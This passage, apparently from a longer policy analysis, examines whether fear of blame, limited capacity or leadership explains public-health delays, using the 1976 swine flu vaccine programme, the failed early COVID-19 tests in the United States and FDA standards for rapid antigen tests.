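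In June 2025 the FDA's new leaders also announced a voucher for companies whose products serve national priorities, aiming to decide on their applications in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. If the capacity explanation is right, an agency with fewer reviewers will slow down, or will examine applications less closely to meet its targets. If the leadership explanation is right, decisions will follow the preferences of the people in charge, and those preferences can have more influence when officials choose which companies get a voucher than when one deadline applies to everyone.

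## The 1976 swine flu vaccine and the punishment of a visible error

Henry Miller, whom Klein and Tabarrok quote, says the 1976 swine flu vaccine prevented flu but had a rare side effect that nobody knew about, and that the press and Congress then punished the people responsible. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, replaced the CDC's director after the programme collapsed and commissioned an official review from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) confirm that officials were punished for a visible error. But they also found that the same officials had gone ahead partly because they feared blame for doing too little.

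### One dead recruit and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the CDC, the federal agency that tracks disease and advises on vaccination, found that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it, and scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Investigators eventually found 13 sick men and signs that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. They searched the rest of New Jersey, other Army camps and foreign countries, and by March had found no other case of it spreading between people.

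Manufacturers, who grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if the manufacturers slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. David Sencer was the CDC's director and Donald Millar ran the programme for him, so their article is partly a defence of their own work.

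On March 10 the CDC's advisory committee on immunization agreed that a pandemic was possible. Neustadt and Fineberg learned that most members privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but the members did not discuss these figures at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

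Sencer then wrote a memo that combined making the vaccine and giving it to the whole population in one "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. Only the order for eggs was that urgent. He described widespread swine flu as a "strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. On March 24 President Gerald Ford appeared before reporters with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every man, woman and child in the country.

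### Fear of blame for doing nothing

Nobody in this chain held the vaccine back, which suggests that officials don't always fear wrong approvals more than wrongful delays. The interviews suggest that they feared being blamed for withholding it. A CDC staff member called it a "no-win situation", because millions of people would be angry if a pandemic came and they couldn't get shots in time, and would accuse the agency of crying wolf if it didn't come. Either John Seal or Harry Meyer, both senior health officials, asked Sencer to imagine a pandemic after which the public learned that the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Mathews said that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. One participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", because someone would leak it if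 Ford refused.

In the first section's model, v was high. People had grown up with their parents' stories of 1918, so they could already picture the deaths from delay, and they would know which officials had left the vaccine unused. The incentive explanation predicts haste in these conditions.

But blame does not explain everything. The CDC staff who expected trouble either way believed their profession obliged them to prevent disease if they could, and Neustadt and Fineberg judged that this belief outweighed the staff's wish to protect the agency. Others saw a chance to show the country what preventive medicine could do.

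Neustadt and Fineberg found that Sencer pushed the vaccine programme on his superiors, and that Ford's advisers warned him it would do him no good in the election. At the time, many people suspected Ford of ordering the programme to win votes, since he was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination.

Presidential pressure came later and made the programme harder to reconsider. By July nobody had found another case anywhere in the world, and insurers were refusing to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". Most specialists sensed that the odds were dropping every week, but Cooper's answer didn't convey this, and Ford carried on. He pressed Congress to let people who claimed injury from the vaccine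 sue the government instead of the manufacturers. Congress agreed in August, days after an outbreak at an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania had briefly looked like swine flu. The illness was later named Legionnaires' disease. Sencer and Millar themselves concluded that a programme is harder to change or stop once it is a presidential initiative.

### Real and imagined victims

Vaccination began on October 1. On October 11, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after receiving shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Television crews arrived, and the county and nine states suspended vaccination. Millar pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine, Ford had his own shot on television, and the suspended programmes began to resume within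 days. The incentive explanation usually assumes that the public notices harm a product has caused, but in Pittsburgh officials had to answer for deaths the vaccine hadn't caused.

Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves upwards, was a real side effect. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a case in a vaccinated patient, and more cases followed. In a CDC comparison, vaccinated people appeared to be eleven times as likely as unvaccinated people to develop the syndrome. Their risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. Cooper suspended the programme on December 16. Between 40 and 45 million people had received the vaccine, so these rates imply roughly 400 cases of paralysis and 20 deaths. Investigators knew of one human case of swine flu that autumn that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

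Whether going ahead was a mistake depends on when the decision is judged. Suppose the programme would kill 20 people whether or not a pandemic came. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the programme would save lives on average as long as it could prevent more than 1,000 deaths in a pandemic, a small number compared with the deaths in 1918. If the chance had dropped to 0.1% by October, it would have to prevent more than 20,000. These figures leave out people who were paralysed but survived, and nobody knew in advance how many people the side effect would harm. They also compare the programme only with doing nothing, although officials could have stored the vaccine until a second outbreak, as Alexander suggested.

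CDC staff rejected stockpiling because a shot takes two weeks to give protection, and air travellers could spread flu across the country in that time. Some sceptical state officials claimed afterwards that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a new outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg sided with the sceptics. They thought it was reasonable to start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer flu, but not to give it to people without more evidence than anyone had in 1976. Sencer and Millar call the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate", but they maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

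Carpenter's case for waiting supports Neustadt and Fineberg here. Nobody can undo an injection, and each month of waiting without a new case added evidence that the pandemic was not coming. The officials could not use that evidence because they had never said what would change their minds.

### A small wrongful delay after the halt

The suspension seemed to harm no one, but it also withheld a vaccine that old and sick people could have used. Manufacturers had mixed much of their vaccine against Victoria flu, the ordinary strain at the time, with the swine flu vaccine. On January 14, 1977, the advisory committee recommended releasing the mixture to people at high risk. Cooper told Sencer that he agreed but would not act, because a new administration would take office within days and no Victoria flu was circulating in the country. Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home twelve days after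 his refusal.

Cooper may simply have thought it proper to leave the decision to his successors. Even so, he accepted the case for the vaccine but held it back when releasing it would have exposed him to criticism and waiting would not. Miller's supervisor did much the same with insulin.

Califano, by contrast, released the mixed vaccine in February, less than two months after the first reports of paralysis ended the national programme. He first held an open meeting with outside experts, with television cameras present, and could tell reporters afterwards that they had heard everything he had. This seems to have protected him, since the newspapers praised both the decision and the way he made it. An official can therefore take a visible risk soon after a scandal if he can show the public his reasons.

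### Why Sencer lost his job

After Jimmy Carter defeated Ford in November 1976, Califano wanted new people in charge of health, and at the end of January his team decided to replace Sencer. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the team felt that after more than ten years he had run the CDC for too long, that swine flu had made him less effective, and that this was a good moment for a change. The department's undersecretary told Sencer privately on February 4. Three days later a wire service reported the news while Sencer and Califano were at the televised vaccine meeting. Reporters watched the two men talking, and nearly everyone concluded that Califano had fired him on the spot to distance himself from the programme.

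The dismissal was thus partly a case of a new government replacing personnel, as new governments ordinarily do. But whether it deterred other officials depended on why they thought it happened, and Sencer's colleagues had little doubt that it was a punishment. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job".

Miller uses the case to explain caution at the FDA, but Sencer, the best-known official to lose his job over it, worked at the CDC. Harry Meyer ran the FDA bureau that licensed the vaccine, and Neustadt and Fineberg's account of the aftermath mentions no penalty for him. Sencer also had a kind of job protection that Miller says should free officials to think only of the public. Business Record, a business newspaper, reports that until 1983 the CDC's director was a civil servant whose job did not depend on which party held the White House.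 Sencer still lost the post less than three weeks after a new president took office.

The CDC's reputation suffered as well. A television science reporter said that it had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. Brink Lindsey's point that a wrong approval can damage trust for years applies here, and it gives regulators a reason for caution unrelated to their careers.

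If the punishment had frightened the CDC, its effects should have been strongest in the next few years, but the record for those years is mixed. In March 1977 the agency proposed no federal flu programme for the coming season. Within a year, however, a new strain, Russian flu, reached the United States, and CDC staff helped to design a federal grant for about 30 million doses, aimed at people at high risk. They wanted to make the grant permanent. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". The staff were still willing to act, though on a smaller scale, which the mildness of Russian flu was enough to justify.

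### From Sencer to COVID-19

Michael Lewis, the author of several bestsellers about finance, argues in *The Premonition* (2021) that the CDC was too timid to contain COVID-19 and that its timidity went back to 1976. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, discussing the book in the online magazine Persuasion, says that the agency's failure to recommend a quick national shutdown in early March 2020 was its biggest mistake, ahead of its faulty test. He repeats Lewis's view that this caution began with Sencer's firing. He also gives a version of the incentive explanation, saying that the public blames governments for justifiable risks and never credits them with averting pandemics.

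Lewis claims that one punishment, Sencer's firing, changed one agency for 44 years. This is narrower than the incentive explanation, in which lopsided blame could make every health agency cautious in every decade, even if no one had fired Sencer. Lewis's claim therefore needs different evidence.

The evidence for this is mostly people's recollections. The episode notes for *Michael Lewis on the Pandemic*, on the podcast site Poddtoppen, report that old-timers at the CDC date the change to the aftermath of 1976. Officials and their advisers remembered the case. When swine flu returned in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) used it as the standard for judging the new response, and a writer in The Hedgehog Review (2020) recalled it as perhaps the most memorable case study in the core curriculum at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. But the people who wrote about it drew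 different lessons, and Sencer's own was that it is better to overreact than to underreact.

The 2009 outbreak provides the closest thing to a link. Carter Mecher, a doctor and one of the heroes of Lewis's book, recommended closing schools. The CDC advised against it, apparently because it did not want to be proved wrong, according to the New Statesman (2021). President Obama kept the schools open. Inference's *Expertise Unheeded* reports that the virus infected 40 to 80 million Americans and killed about 12,500, and calls the decision right for the wrong reasons. That success may have done more to encourage waiting in 2020 than a firing that took place before many of the agency's staff had started their careers. Officials in 2020 also had a simpler reason to hesitate, because without working tests they could not see how far the virus had spread.

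Lewis's second explanation is political control of the agency. The director's job became a political appointment under Reagan, and Lewis thinks the CDC lost its independence as a result. The biologist William Haseltine, in *The Premonition By Michael Lewis Highlights A Longstanding Need For Structural Reform*, likewise says that the president's power to hire and fire the director produces yes-men. This is closer to the leadership explanation. A director who fears the president will act or hold back as the president wishes, whereas one who fears visible errors will hesitate under any president.

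More independence would not necessarily have produced better decisions. Sencer had a great deal of independence in 1976 and used it to rush his elected superiors into a programme they had no time to examine. Fukuyama gives the opposite example of Sweden, whose constitution leaves such decisions to independent agencies. In 2020 Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist at its public health agency, chose much lighter restrictions than the rest of Europe. Fukuyama wants politicians to defer to experts often but not to let them set national policy, because epidemiologists are trained to protect health and somebody else has to weigh health against jobs and schooling.

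## The first COVID-19 tests in the United States, early 2020

For most of February 2020 the United States had one authorized test for COVID-19, and it failed in most of the public laboratories that tried it. University and hospital laboratories were building their own tests, but the FDA would not let them test patients without an emergency use authorization (EUA). Some people blame the FDA for the lost month, some the CDC, and some the politicians who oversaw both, and each group can point to a real failure. Dividing the blame requires estimating how many tests Americans would have had if just one of these failures had been avoided.

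### One test for the whole country

When a new disease appears, the CDC usually designs the first test and sends it to state and city public health laboratories, which use it to trace the outbreak until companies can sell tests in bulk. In January 2020 CDC scientists designed a COVID-19 test in seven days. On January 31 Alex Azar, the health secretary, declared a public health emergency, and on February 4 he made the further declaration that allows the FDA to issue EUAs for tests. The FDA authorized the CDC's test that day. It had received the complete application only the day before, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees both agencies.

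The emergency loosened requirements for companies selling test kits but tightened them for hospital and university laboratories. These laboratories often build their own tests for their patients, called laboratory-developed tests, and the FDA normally lets them do so without its permission. The Washington Post's *Inside the coronavirus testing failure* explains that after the emergency declaration, they needed an EUA too. Kazman complained that the 1962 law had made official inaction amount to refusal instead of approval, and the declaration had the same effect on university tests.

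On February 8, technicians in New York City ran the CDC's kit on distilled water and got a positive result. One of the kit's components, N3, was giving false positives, and BuzzFeed News reports that 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried the kit could not get N3 to work. They might have been able to test without N3, but the FDA had authorized only the complete kit. On February 16, CDC and FDA officials discussed dropping N3, and the FDA gave permission on February 26.

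Three days later the FDA let qualified laboratories start using their own tests once they had checked them, provided they applied for an EUA within 15 working days. The manufacturers Roche and Thermo Fisher received authorization about two weeks after that. The large commercial laboratories Quest and LabCorp began to expand their testing in the week of March 9, according to *What Went Wrong With COVID-19 Testing* (Brennan, 2020), and by the end of the month the country was running about 100,000 tests a day.

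By February 12, American laboratories had run 2,009 tests. South Korea was testing 1,000 people a day by mid-February and more than 10,000 a day by the end of the month.

### The case against the FDA's rule

Evans and Clayton (2020), in *Deadly Delay*, argue that the FDA had no clear right to demand emergency use authorizations (EUAs) from laboratories that built their own tests, and call its intervention "possibly the deadliest regulatory overreach in U.S. history". The law on EUAs covers medical products, meaning drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines. They agree that the CDC needed an EUA, because a kit that one laboratory ships to others is a product. But they argue that a test a laboratory builds and runs itself is part of a professional service. They compare it to reading glasses that a doctor makes to wear while writing prescriptions, which nobody would expect the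 FDA to regulate.

Another law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), governs laboratory services, and a different agency enforces it. Congress passed it after inaccurate smear tests for cervical cancer had led to needless treatment for healthy women and missed disease in others, so CLIA, like the 1962 drug law, was a response to visible victims. CLIA already requires a laboratory to check a new test's accuracy before reporting results. The FDA asked for much the same checks and did not repeat them itself. According to Evans and Clayton, the FDA added only an earlier look at the laboratory's data.

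Evans and Clayton trace the policy to worries about genetic tests, which can be accurate without telling a patient anything useful. The FDA had claimed authority over laboratories' own tests since 1992, largely with genetic tests in mind, and in 2020 it applied the same approach to a virus, for which an accurate result is useful. It set out its demands in guidance documents, which are not legally binding. Laboratories complied anyway, because busy scientists tend to assume that whatever a regulator writes is law, and those who know better rarely want to fight the regulator. By July 21, 37 laboratories had obtained emergency use authorizations (EUAs) that, if Evans and Clayton are right, they had never needed.

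Evans and Clayton's argument has weak points. They admit that laboratory-developed tests seem to fit the legal definition of a medical device, and that the government has sometimes enforced CLIA laxly. The first guidance document they object to dates from February 29, the day the FDA relaxed its demand, so it can't explain the delays in the weeks before. In those weeks laboratories heard from the FDA directly, and one in Seattle that was testing swabs from a flu study had to stop on February 16 because it lacked the agency's approval. To show the harm of small delays, they cite an estimate of at least 36,000 deaths, but that estimate is for late lockdowns, not late tests.

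Javitt, Gibbs and colleagues (2020) point out in *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* that the FDA claims authority over laboratory-developed tests but usually chooses not to exercise it, and could have made the same choice for COVID-19. They advise companies that make such tests, so they are not neutral, but this part of their account is hard to dispute. In August 2020 HHS announced that the FDA could not regulate these tests without first making a formal rule.

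If the FDA had left laboratories alone from the start, the clearest gain would have been in Seattle. Alex Greninger, an assistant director of the University of Washington's virology laboratory, began buying supplies for a test on January 16. His laboratory tested 30 patients on March 2, the first Monday after the FDA changed its policy, and 202 patients two days later. It eventually ran more than 2,800 tests a day. If it had started on February 20, the day after he emailed his data to the FDA, and had run 200 tests a day, it would have run 2,200 by March 1. That is more than the whole country had run by February 12, and the tests would have been in one of the first places where the virus was spreading. The FDA says, however, that his data did not yet show the test would work.

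Few laboratories were as far along as his. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted only seven that told the FDA in the first week that they were starting, and the FDA said many others had no test or no virus samples to check one with. One of the seven later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three had design or validation problems. The rule itself may have kept the number down, since many laboratories did not know they could apply for an EUA and may never have tried to build a test. By late March, 65 laboratories had taken up the offer.

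Even so, university laboratories could not have run millions of tests, and the manufacturers who could supply that many needed EUAs under any reading of the law. Lifting the rule alone would have given a few cities an early warning, which might have been very valuable, but it would not have given the country enough tests.

### A test kit from a laboratory with three scientists

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Before the pandemic, the CDC laboratory that made the kit had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. It did research on respiratory viruses other than flu and had no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people and got about 13, some of them part-time.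 He therefore managed the work, took part in every stage and then had to find out why the kit had failed.

The laboratory also needed copies of the virus's genes to check that its kit worked. Outside manufacturers could not supply them for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made them at the same time as the kit's chemicals, although it normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination. The CDC sent out the kits before its staff had finished the quality checks. HHS lawyers blamed contamination in the first laboratory for the faulty kits, while a CDC official later cited genetic evidence pointing to the second. The CDC's own analysis did not establish whether contamination or a process error was at fault.

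The CDC had people who knew how to produce a test. Its flu laboratory makes one every year, and the lead scientist asked mainly for staff from there. But the CDC had no procedure for moving them in an emergency, and some employees thought that other units were trying to keep their own teams together. A bigger budget would have helped, but part of the apparent lack of capacity was a failure to share staff, which is closer to a management failure.

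All the pressure on these scientists was to move fast. They told auditors about daily demands for updates and a "make it happen" attitude. According to an NPR report summarised by the trade publication G2 Intelligence, a CDC scientist found on February 6 that the kits might fail up to a third of the time, and the agency sent them out anyway. Like Sencer's staff in 1976, these officials had reason to fear not having the product ready. The CDC showed little of the excessive caution that the incentive explanation predicts.

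If the kits had worked, public laboratories could have started testing around February 8, almost three weeks before the FDA let them drop N3. I can think of no other single fix that would have produced as many tests that month. The lead scientist told HHS lawyers that the CDC released 400 kits, each with enough material to test 800 people, or 320,000 in all.

The CDC's guidelines limited testing to people with symptoms who had travelled from China. The first American whose death officials publicly attributed to the virus had gone untested because he did not meet the travel criteria. The limit existed partly because tests were scarce, so working kits might have led the CDC to relax it. But officials also based it on the belief that only people with symptoms were contagious and that the virus had not yet reached the country, and better kits alone would not have corrected those mistakes.

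Even Tabarrok puts the main early blame on the CDC because its test kit failed, but the FDA was also at fault. The CDC's manufacturing error would have been only a nuisance if laboratories had had other tests to use, but the FDA's rule left the country without a substitute.

### Samples, paperwork and reviewers

To get an emergency use authorization (EUA), a developer had to show that its test could detect the virus in real specimens. The CDC usually gets samples of a new virus before anyone else in the United States, but it had none until it identified the first American patient in January. Some samples became available to others in the second half of February, but only those qualified to handle live virus could get them. Most developers waited until the middle or end of March for samples. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 173 of 226 developers who had looked for material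 to check their tests said that getting it was challenging or somewhat challenging.

On February 29 the FDA began to accept evidence that a test worked based on fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, which laboratories make by adding material such as inactivated virus to human specimens. It eventually authorized 59 requests on this evidence. Patient samples were scarce, but the effect of the shortage on testing depended on how much evidence the FDA required. Lowering that requirement partly made up for the shortage, and the FDA could have lowered it earlier.

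The lower threshold let faulty tests into use. When the FDA later examined 125 requests for laboratory-developed tests, it found design or validation problems in 82 of them. An unnamed FDA official defended the February rule to BuzzFeed News, saying the alternative was a flood of shoddy tests. The agency's looser policy on antibody tests that spring had even worse results. Nobody knows how many patients received false results from the faulty tests, or how the harm from those errors compares with the harm of having no test.

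The FDA's device center, which reviews tests, has its own account of what slowed it down. It commissioned a study from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and accepted the main recommendations. *IT and staffing issues impeded CDRH pandemic test response* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the consultants found that the system for submitting and tracking EUA requests was not fully automated, that the center allocated its staff inefficiently, and that many developers knew little about how to validate a test.

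Greninger spent more than 100 hours on his application, and then an official told him the FDA could not accept it because he had emailed it. He had to copy the files onto a disk and mail it to an office near Washington. The FDA says it reviewed his email promptly anyway, and it began accepting emailed applications that month. At the Mayo Clinic, a third of a 15-person team worked only on data and paperwork for the FDA.

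A shortage of reviewers can't explain the testing delay in February, because there was very little to review. Around February 20 the FDA was in discussions with dozens of developers, but only the CDC had completed a formal application. Requests later passed 100 a month in a division that usually handled about 100 a year, so more reviewers would have helped from March onwards.

FDA officials took the lack of applications as a sign that developers had limited ability or interest. This was true of some developers. Large manufacturers had been left with unsold tests after the Ebola and Zika outbreaks and did not want to repeat the experience. When the FDA allowed them on March 16 to sell tests before authorization, few did so, and one of those complained that insurers would not pay for a test without an EUA. But the application process itself caused part of the apparent lack of interest. Some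 tests, like the drugs that no company develops, may be missing from the record because laboratories gave up on them or never began.

### "A higher level of leadership"

On March 12 the government put Brett Giroir, an assistant health secretary, in charge of testing. When The Washington Post asked him who was responsible for the early delays, he said the problem was bigger than any single agency and that "there needed to be a higher level of leadership and organization". The FDA was insisting that its rules had not been a roadblock, but Giroir replied that if laboratories said the rules were a barrier, "you have to believe them". He thought the February 29 change might have been useful earlier.

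The best evidence for the leadership explanation comes from the two days before that change. On February 27 Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, urged Azar's chief of staff, Brian Harrison, to speed up the approval of new tests. At noon Harrison convened a call with the FDA, the CDC and other agencies and told them to produce a plan before the meeting ended. They worked on a memo into the evening, and on February 29 the FDA announced the new policy. The law and the staff were the same as three weeks earlier, and most developers still had no samples, but the policy changed within two days of a senior official asking for a different decision.

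He could have asked sooner if he had known more. Until February 21, the FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's kit, when only seven were. It learned from the news that something was wrong. Even then, the CDC assured the FDA that those seven laboratories and the CDC's own in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. One person familiar with the emergency declaration told The Washington Post that the FDA's career staff never warned Azar or the agency's leaders about the burden on laboratories. Stephen Hahn, the commissioner, was a cancer doctor whom the Senate had confirmed seven weeks before the declaration.

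Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA until 2019, directs more of his criticism at the CDC. In his book *Uncontrolled Spread*, which BuzzFeed News quotes, he describes it as a place "where functions are bunkered inside rigid siloes" and argues that a future pandemic office should probably be somewhere else. The flu experts who stayed in their own laboratory fit that description. He also says that the Trump administration scrapped a nationwide testing plan that existed at the start of the pandemic.

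Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, assigns blame differently in Healio's *COVID-19 pandemic tested CDC and FDA, exposing cracks* (2023). He says that the CDC's test was never meant for use beyond public health laboratories, that the FDA should have encouraged other laboratories to develop their own, and that HHS should have brought in large private laboratories, as South Korea did. Each man criticizes the agency he didn't run more than the one he did. But both want the federal government to arrange testing on a national scale, which neither agency was responsible for in February.

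Better leaders could have fixed several problems at once by lifting the FDA's rule, lending flu staff to the CDC's respiratory laboratory and signing contracts with manufacturers in January. Leadership therefore explains more of the failure than any other factor, but it is also the easiest explanation to assert, because almost any failure looks avoidable if one imagines a health secretary who saw it coming. Even an excellent secretary would have had no virus samples before the first American case, and would have needed to know by early February that the test kits were failing and that the FDA's rule had blocked the alternatives.

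### Whether anyone weighed the blame

The incentive explanation is that FDA officials held tests back because they expected more blame for a bad test than for a missing one. None of the emails, interview notes and audit findings quoted in these accounts shows an official making that comparison. They show people following procedure, like the official who told Greninger that his application had not come through the Document Control Center. Hahn publicly defended the agency's approach by saying the country had "a test that the American people can trust", which gives a reason for caution but doesn't show that fear of blame motivated it.

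The closest thing to evidence that officials weighed blame comes from the CDC. On January 16 the World Health Organization published instructions for a German test that dozens of countries went on to use. An unnamed CDC employee told BuzzFeed News that copying it would have been politically impossible under Trump: "Imagine the backlash we would have had". The employee was speaking long afterwards, and described blame for using a foreign test, not a bad one. Xiaoyan Lu, the microbiologist who designed the CDC's test, gave HHS lawyers a simpler reason, that the scientists thought they could make a better one.

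The lack of a document showing that officials feared blame doesn't refute the incentive explanation. Officials have little reason to put such a fear in writing, and Miller knew of his supervisor's fear only because the supervisor told him. Following procedure is also a good way to avoid blame, so frightened officials and dutiful ones would leave similar records.

The decision about N3 is perhaps the most suggestive. Each laboratory had to try the kit on distilled water before using it on patients, so a kit that still gave false positives without N3 would have failed in the laboratory and done little harm. In the first section's formula, that means a low H and so a low threshold, yet ten days passed between the first discussion and the FDA's permission. The FDA had reasons to hesitate, because a few laboratories had reported trouble with a second component, and dropping N3 might have made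 the test miss infections. It waited for CDC data showing that the test would not miss infections without N3. A fearful official would have waited for those data, but so would a careful one who didn't realise how few laboratories were testing.

The timing of the FDA's change of policy also fits the incentive explanation. By late February the failure of the CDC's kit was national news, and on February 24 the association of public health laboratories formally asked Hahn to relax the rules. The FDA lowered its threshold after the delay had become visible. But it had also learned only that week how little testing was going on, and Harrison had demanded a plan. Publicity, information and pressure from above all changed within about eight days, so the timing doesn't establish which of them led the agency to act.

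## Rapid home tests, 2020 to 2021

In the autumn of 2021, Americans went from pharmacy to pharmacy looking for a $23.99 pack of two rapid COVID-19 tests, while people in Britain could get free ones delivered to their homes. ProPublica's *Here's Why Rapid COVID Tests Are So Expensive and Hard to Find*, published that November, blamed both the FDA's strictness and the government's failure to pay for tests. This shortage lasted much longer than the one in February 2020, and FDA officials defended their policy in public, so their reasoning is easier to examine.

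### What counts as a missed infection

American laboratories mostly used PCR (polymerase chain reaction) tests, which copy the virus's genetic material until even a trace is detectable. These tests are very accurate, but results could take days. A rapid antigen test checks a swab for the virus's proteins and gives a result in about 15 minutes. It needs more virus than PCR does, so its sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, is lower.

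The FDA judged antigen tests by their sensitivity, the share of infections found by a laboratory test that the antigen test also found. Gibbs and Javitt report in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that the agency wanted a sensitivity of 80% to 90%, depending on the use, and that companies falling even slightly short were unlikely to get an emergency use authorization (EUA). The two lawyers, who represent test companies, think this was stricter than the "may be effective" standard for EUAs.

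FDA officials feared that infected people would get a negative result, feel safe and spread the virus. Jeff Shuren, head of the FDA's device center, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, wrote in October 2020 that every COVID-19 test had so far required a prescription, so that clinicians could interpret the results.

That autumn, Roy Parker, Daniel Larremore and the Harvard epidemiologist Michael Mina argued that officials should measure how many infections a routine of testing would catch, given how often people tested and how soon they learned the result, rather than the accuracy of a single test.

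The case for rapid tests rests on how the virus grows. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, put the detection limit of a PCR test at about 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre, and that of a rapid test at about 100,000. But samples with fewer than a million copies contained little or no virus that could infect anyone. In a newly infected person, the amount of virus rises from the first limit to the second in roughly a day, so a PCR test detects an infection only about a day earlier. That estimate came from data on influenza and on ferrets, because nobody had yet measured the virus's early growth well in people.

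They then simulated 10,000 infections, using tests whose detection limits differed by a factor of 100. Testing everyone weekly removed 62% to 66% of the infectiousness, depending on the test, and testing every two weeks removed 45% to 47%. Doubling the frequency had a much larger effect than using the more sensitive test.

### A worse test used more often

Suppose 100 people catch the virus and each is infectious for six days. Under one plan, everyone takes a PCR test every 14 days. The test detects 95% of infectious people, but results take two days, so it helps only if someone takes it in their first four days of being infectious. The chance of that is 4/14, so the plan finds about 27 of the 100 (95% × 4/14) while they can still infect others.

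Under the other plan, everyone takes an antigen test every three days and learns the result at once. The test detects only 70% of infectious people, but each person takes it twice while infectious. The chance that both tests miss is 30% × 30%, or 9%, so the plan finds 91 of every 100 infectious people.

The antigen plan also finds cases earlier. People caught by the first antigen test have an average of four and a half infectious days left, and those caught by the second have one and a half. If everyone who tests positive stays home from then on, the antigen plan prevents 58% of all infectious days and the PCR plan prevents 9%.

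The two antigen results may not be independent, since someone who swabs badly once may do it again. Even if the second test found nobody new, the antigen plan would still find 70 people. Cooperation matters more. If only one person in six followed the antigen plan, it would prevent about as many infectious days as a PCR plan that everyone followed.

*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (Paltiel, Zheng and Walensky, 2020) found a similar pattern in a model of a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Testing every two days with a 70%-sensitive test led to 243 infections. Testing weekly with a 90%-sensitive test led to 1,118 infections and cost about $500,000 more, because the model assumed that the more sensitive test cost $50 and the other $10.

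The bigger worry was false positives. With daily testing and a test that wrongly flagged 2% of uninfected students, the isolation dormitory held an average of 116 students, of whom 95 were not infected. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.3% reduced the 95 to 15. This is a drawback of frequent testing, and it suggests the FDA should have cared more about healthy people who test positive than about some of the infections antigen tests miss.

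In the American Society for Microbiology's *SARS-CoV-2 Testing*, microbiologists made the fair objection that frequent testing might make up for lower sensitivity, but nobody had real-world data showing that it did. Early studies were also discouraging. *An optimized stepwise algorithm combining rapid antigen and RT-qPCR for screening* found that antigen tests alone would have risked misdiagnosing 1,314 of 4,691 patients, or 28%, and cites a review in which average sensitivity was 56%. These figures count a negative result as a missed infection for anyone with traces of virus, even people who couldn't infect others. If the antigen test in the example detected only 50% of infectious people, the plan would still prevent 44% of infectious days.

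The two sides were partly considering different uses for the tests. A feverish patient who wants to know whether she has COVID-19 needs a sensitive test, as the FDA's standard required, but a school that tests pupils twice a week to find infectious ones can accept a less sensitive test. In March 2021 the FDA accepted much of this argument and let companies sell tests for repeated home use without first submitting data on people who had no symptoms.

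### An estimate of 117,000 lives

The best-known estimate of the harm from the delay comes from *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests*, an October 2020 working paper by the economists Andrew Atkeson, Michael Droste and James Stock, with Mina. Rinehart, in *Improving the FDA*, a paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, reports their finding that rapid tests available from June 1 to the end of 2020 would have prevented 117,000 deaths and raised GDP by $395 billion. Those deaths were roughly half of all American COVID-19 deaths in those seven months.

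Atkeson and his colleagues combined a model of the epidemic with a model of the economy, and allowed for people who test positive but don't isolate. Their result depends on how many people do this, which nobody could measure in advance. They also had to project the last months of the year. Mina was the leading advocate of the policy they were assessing.

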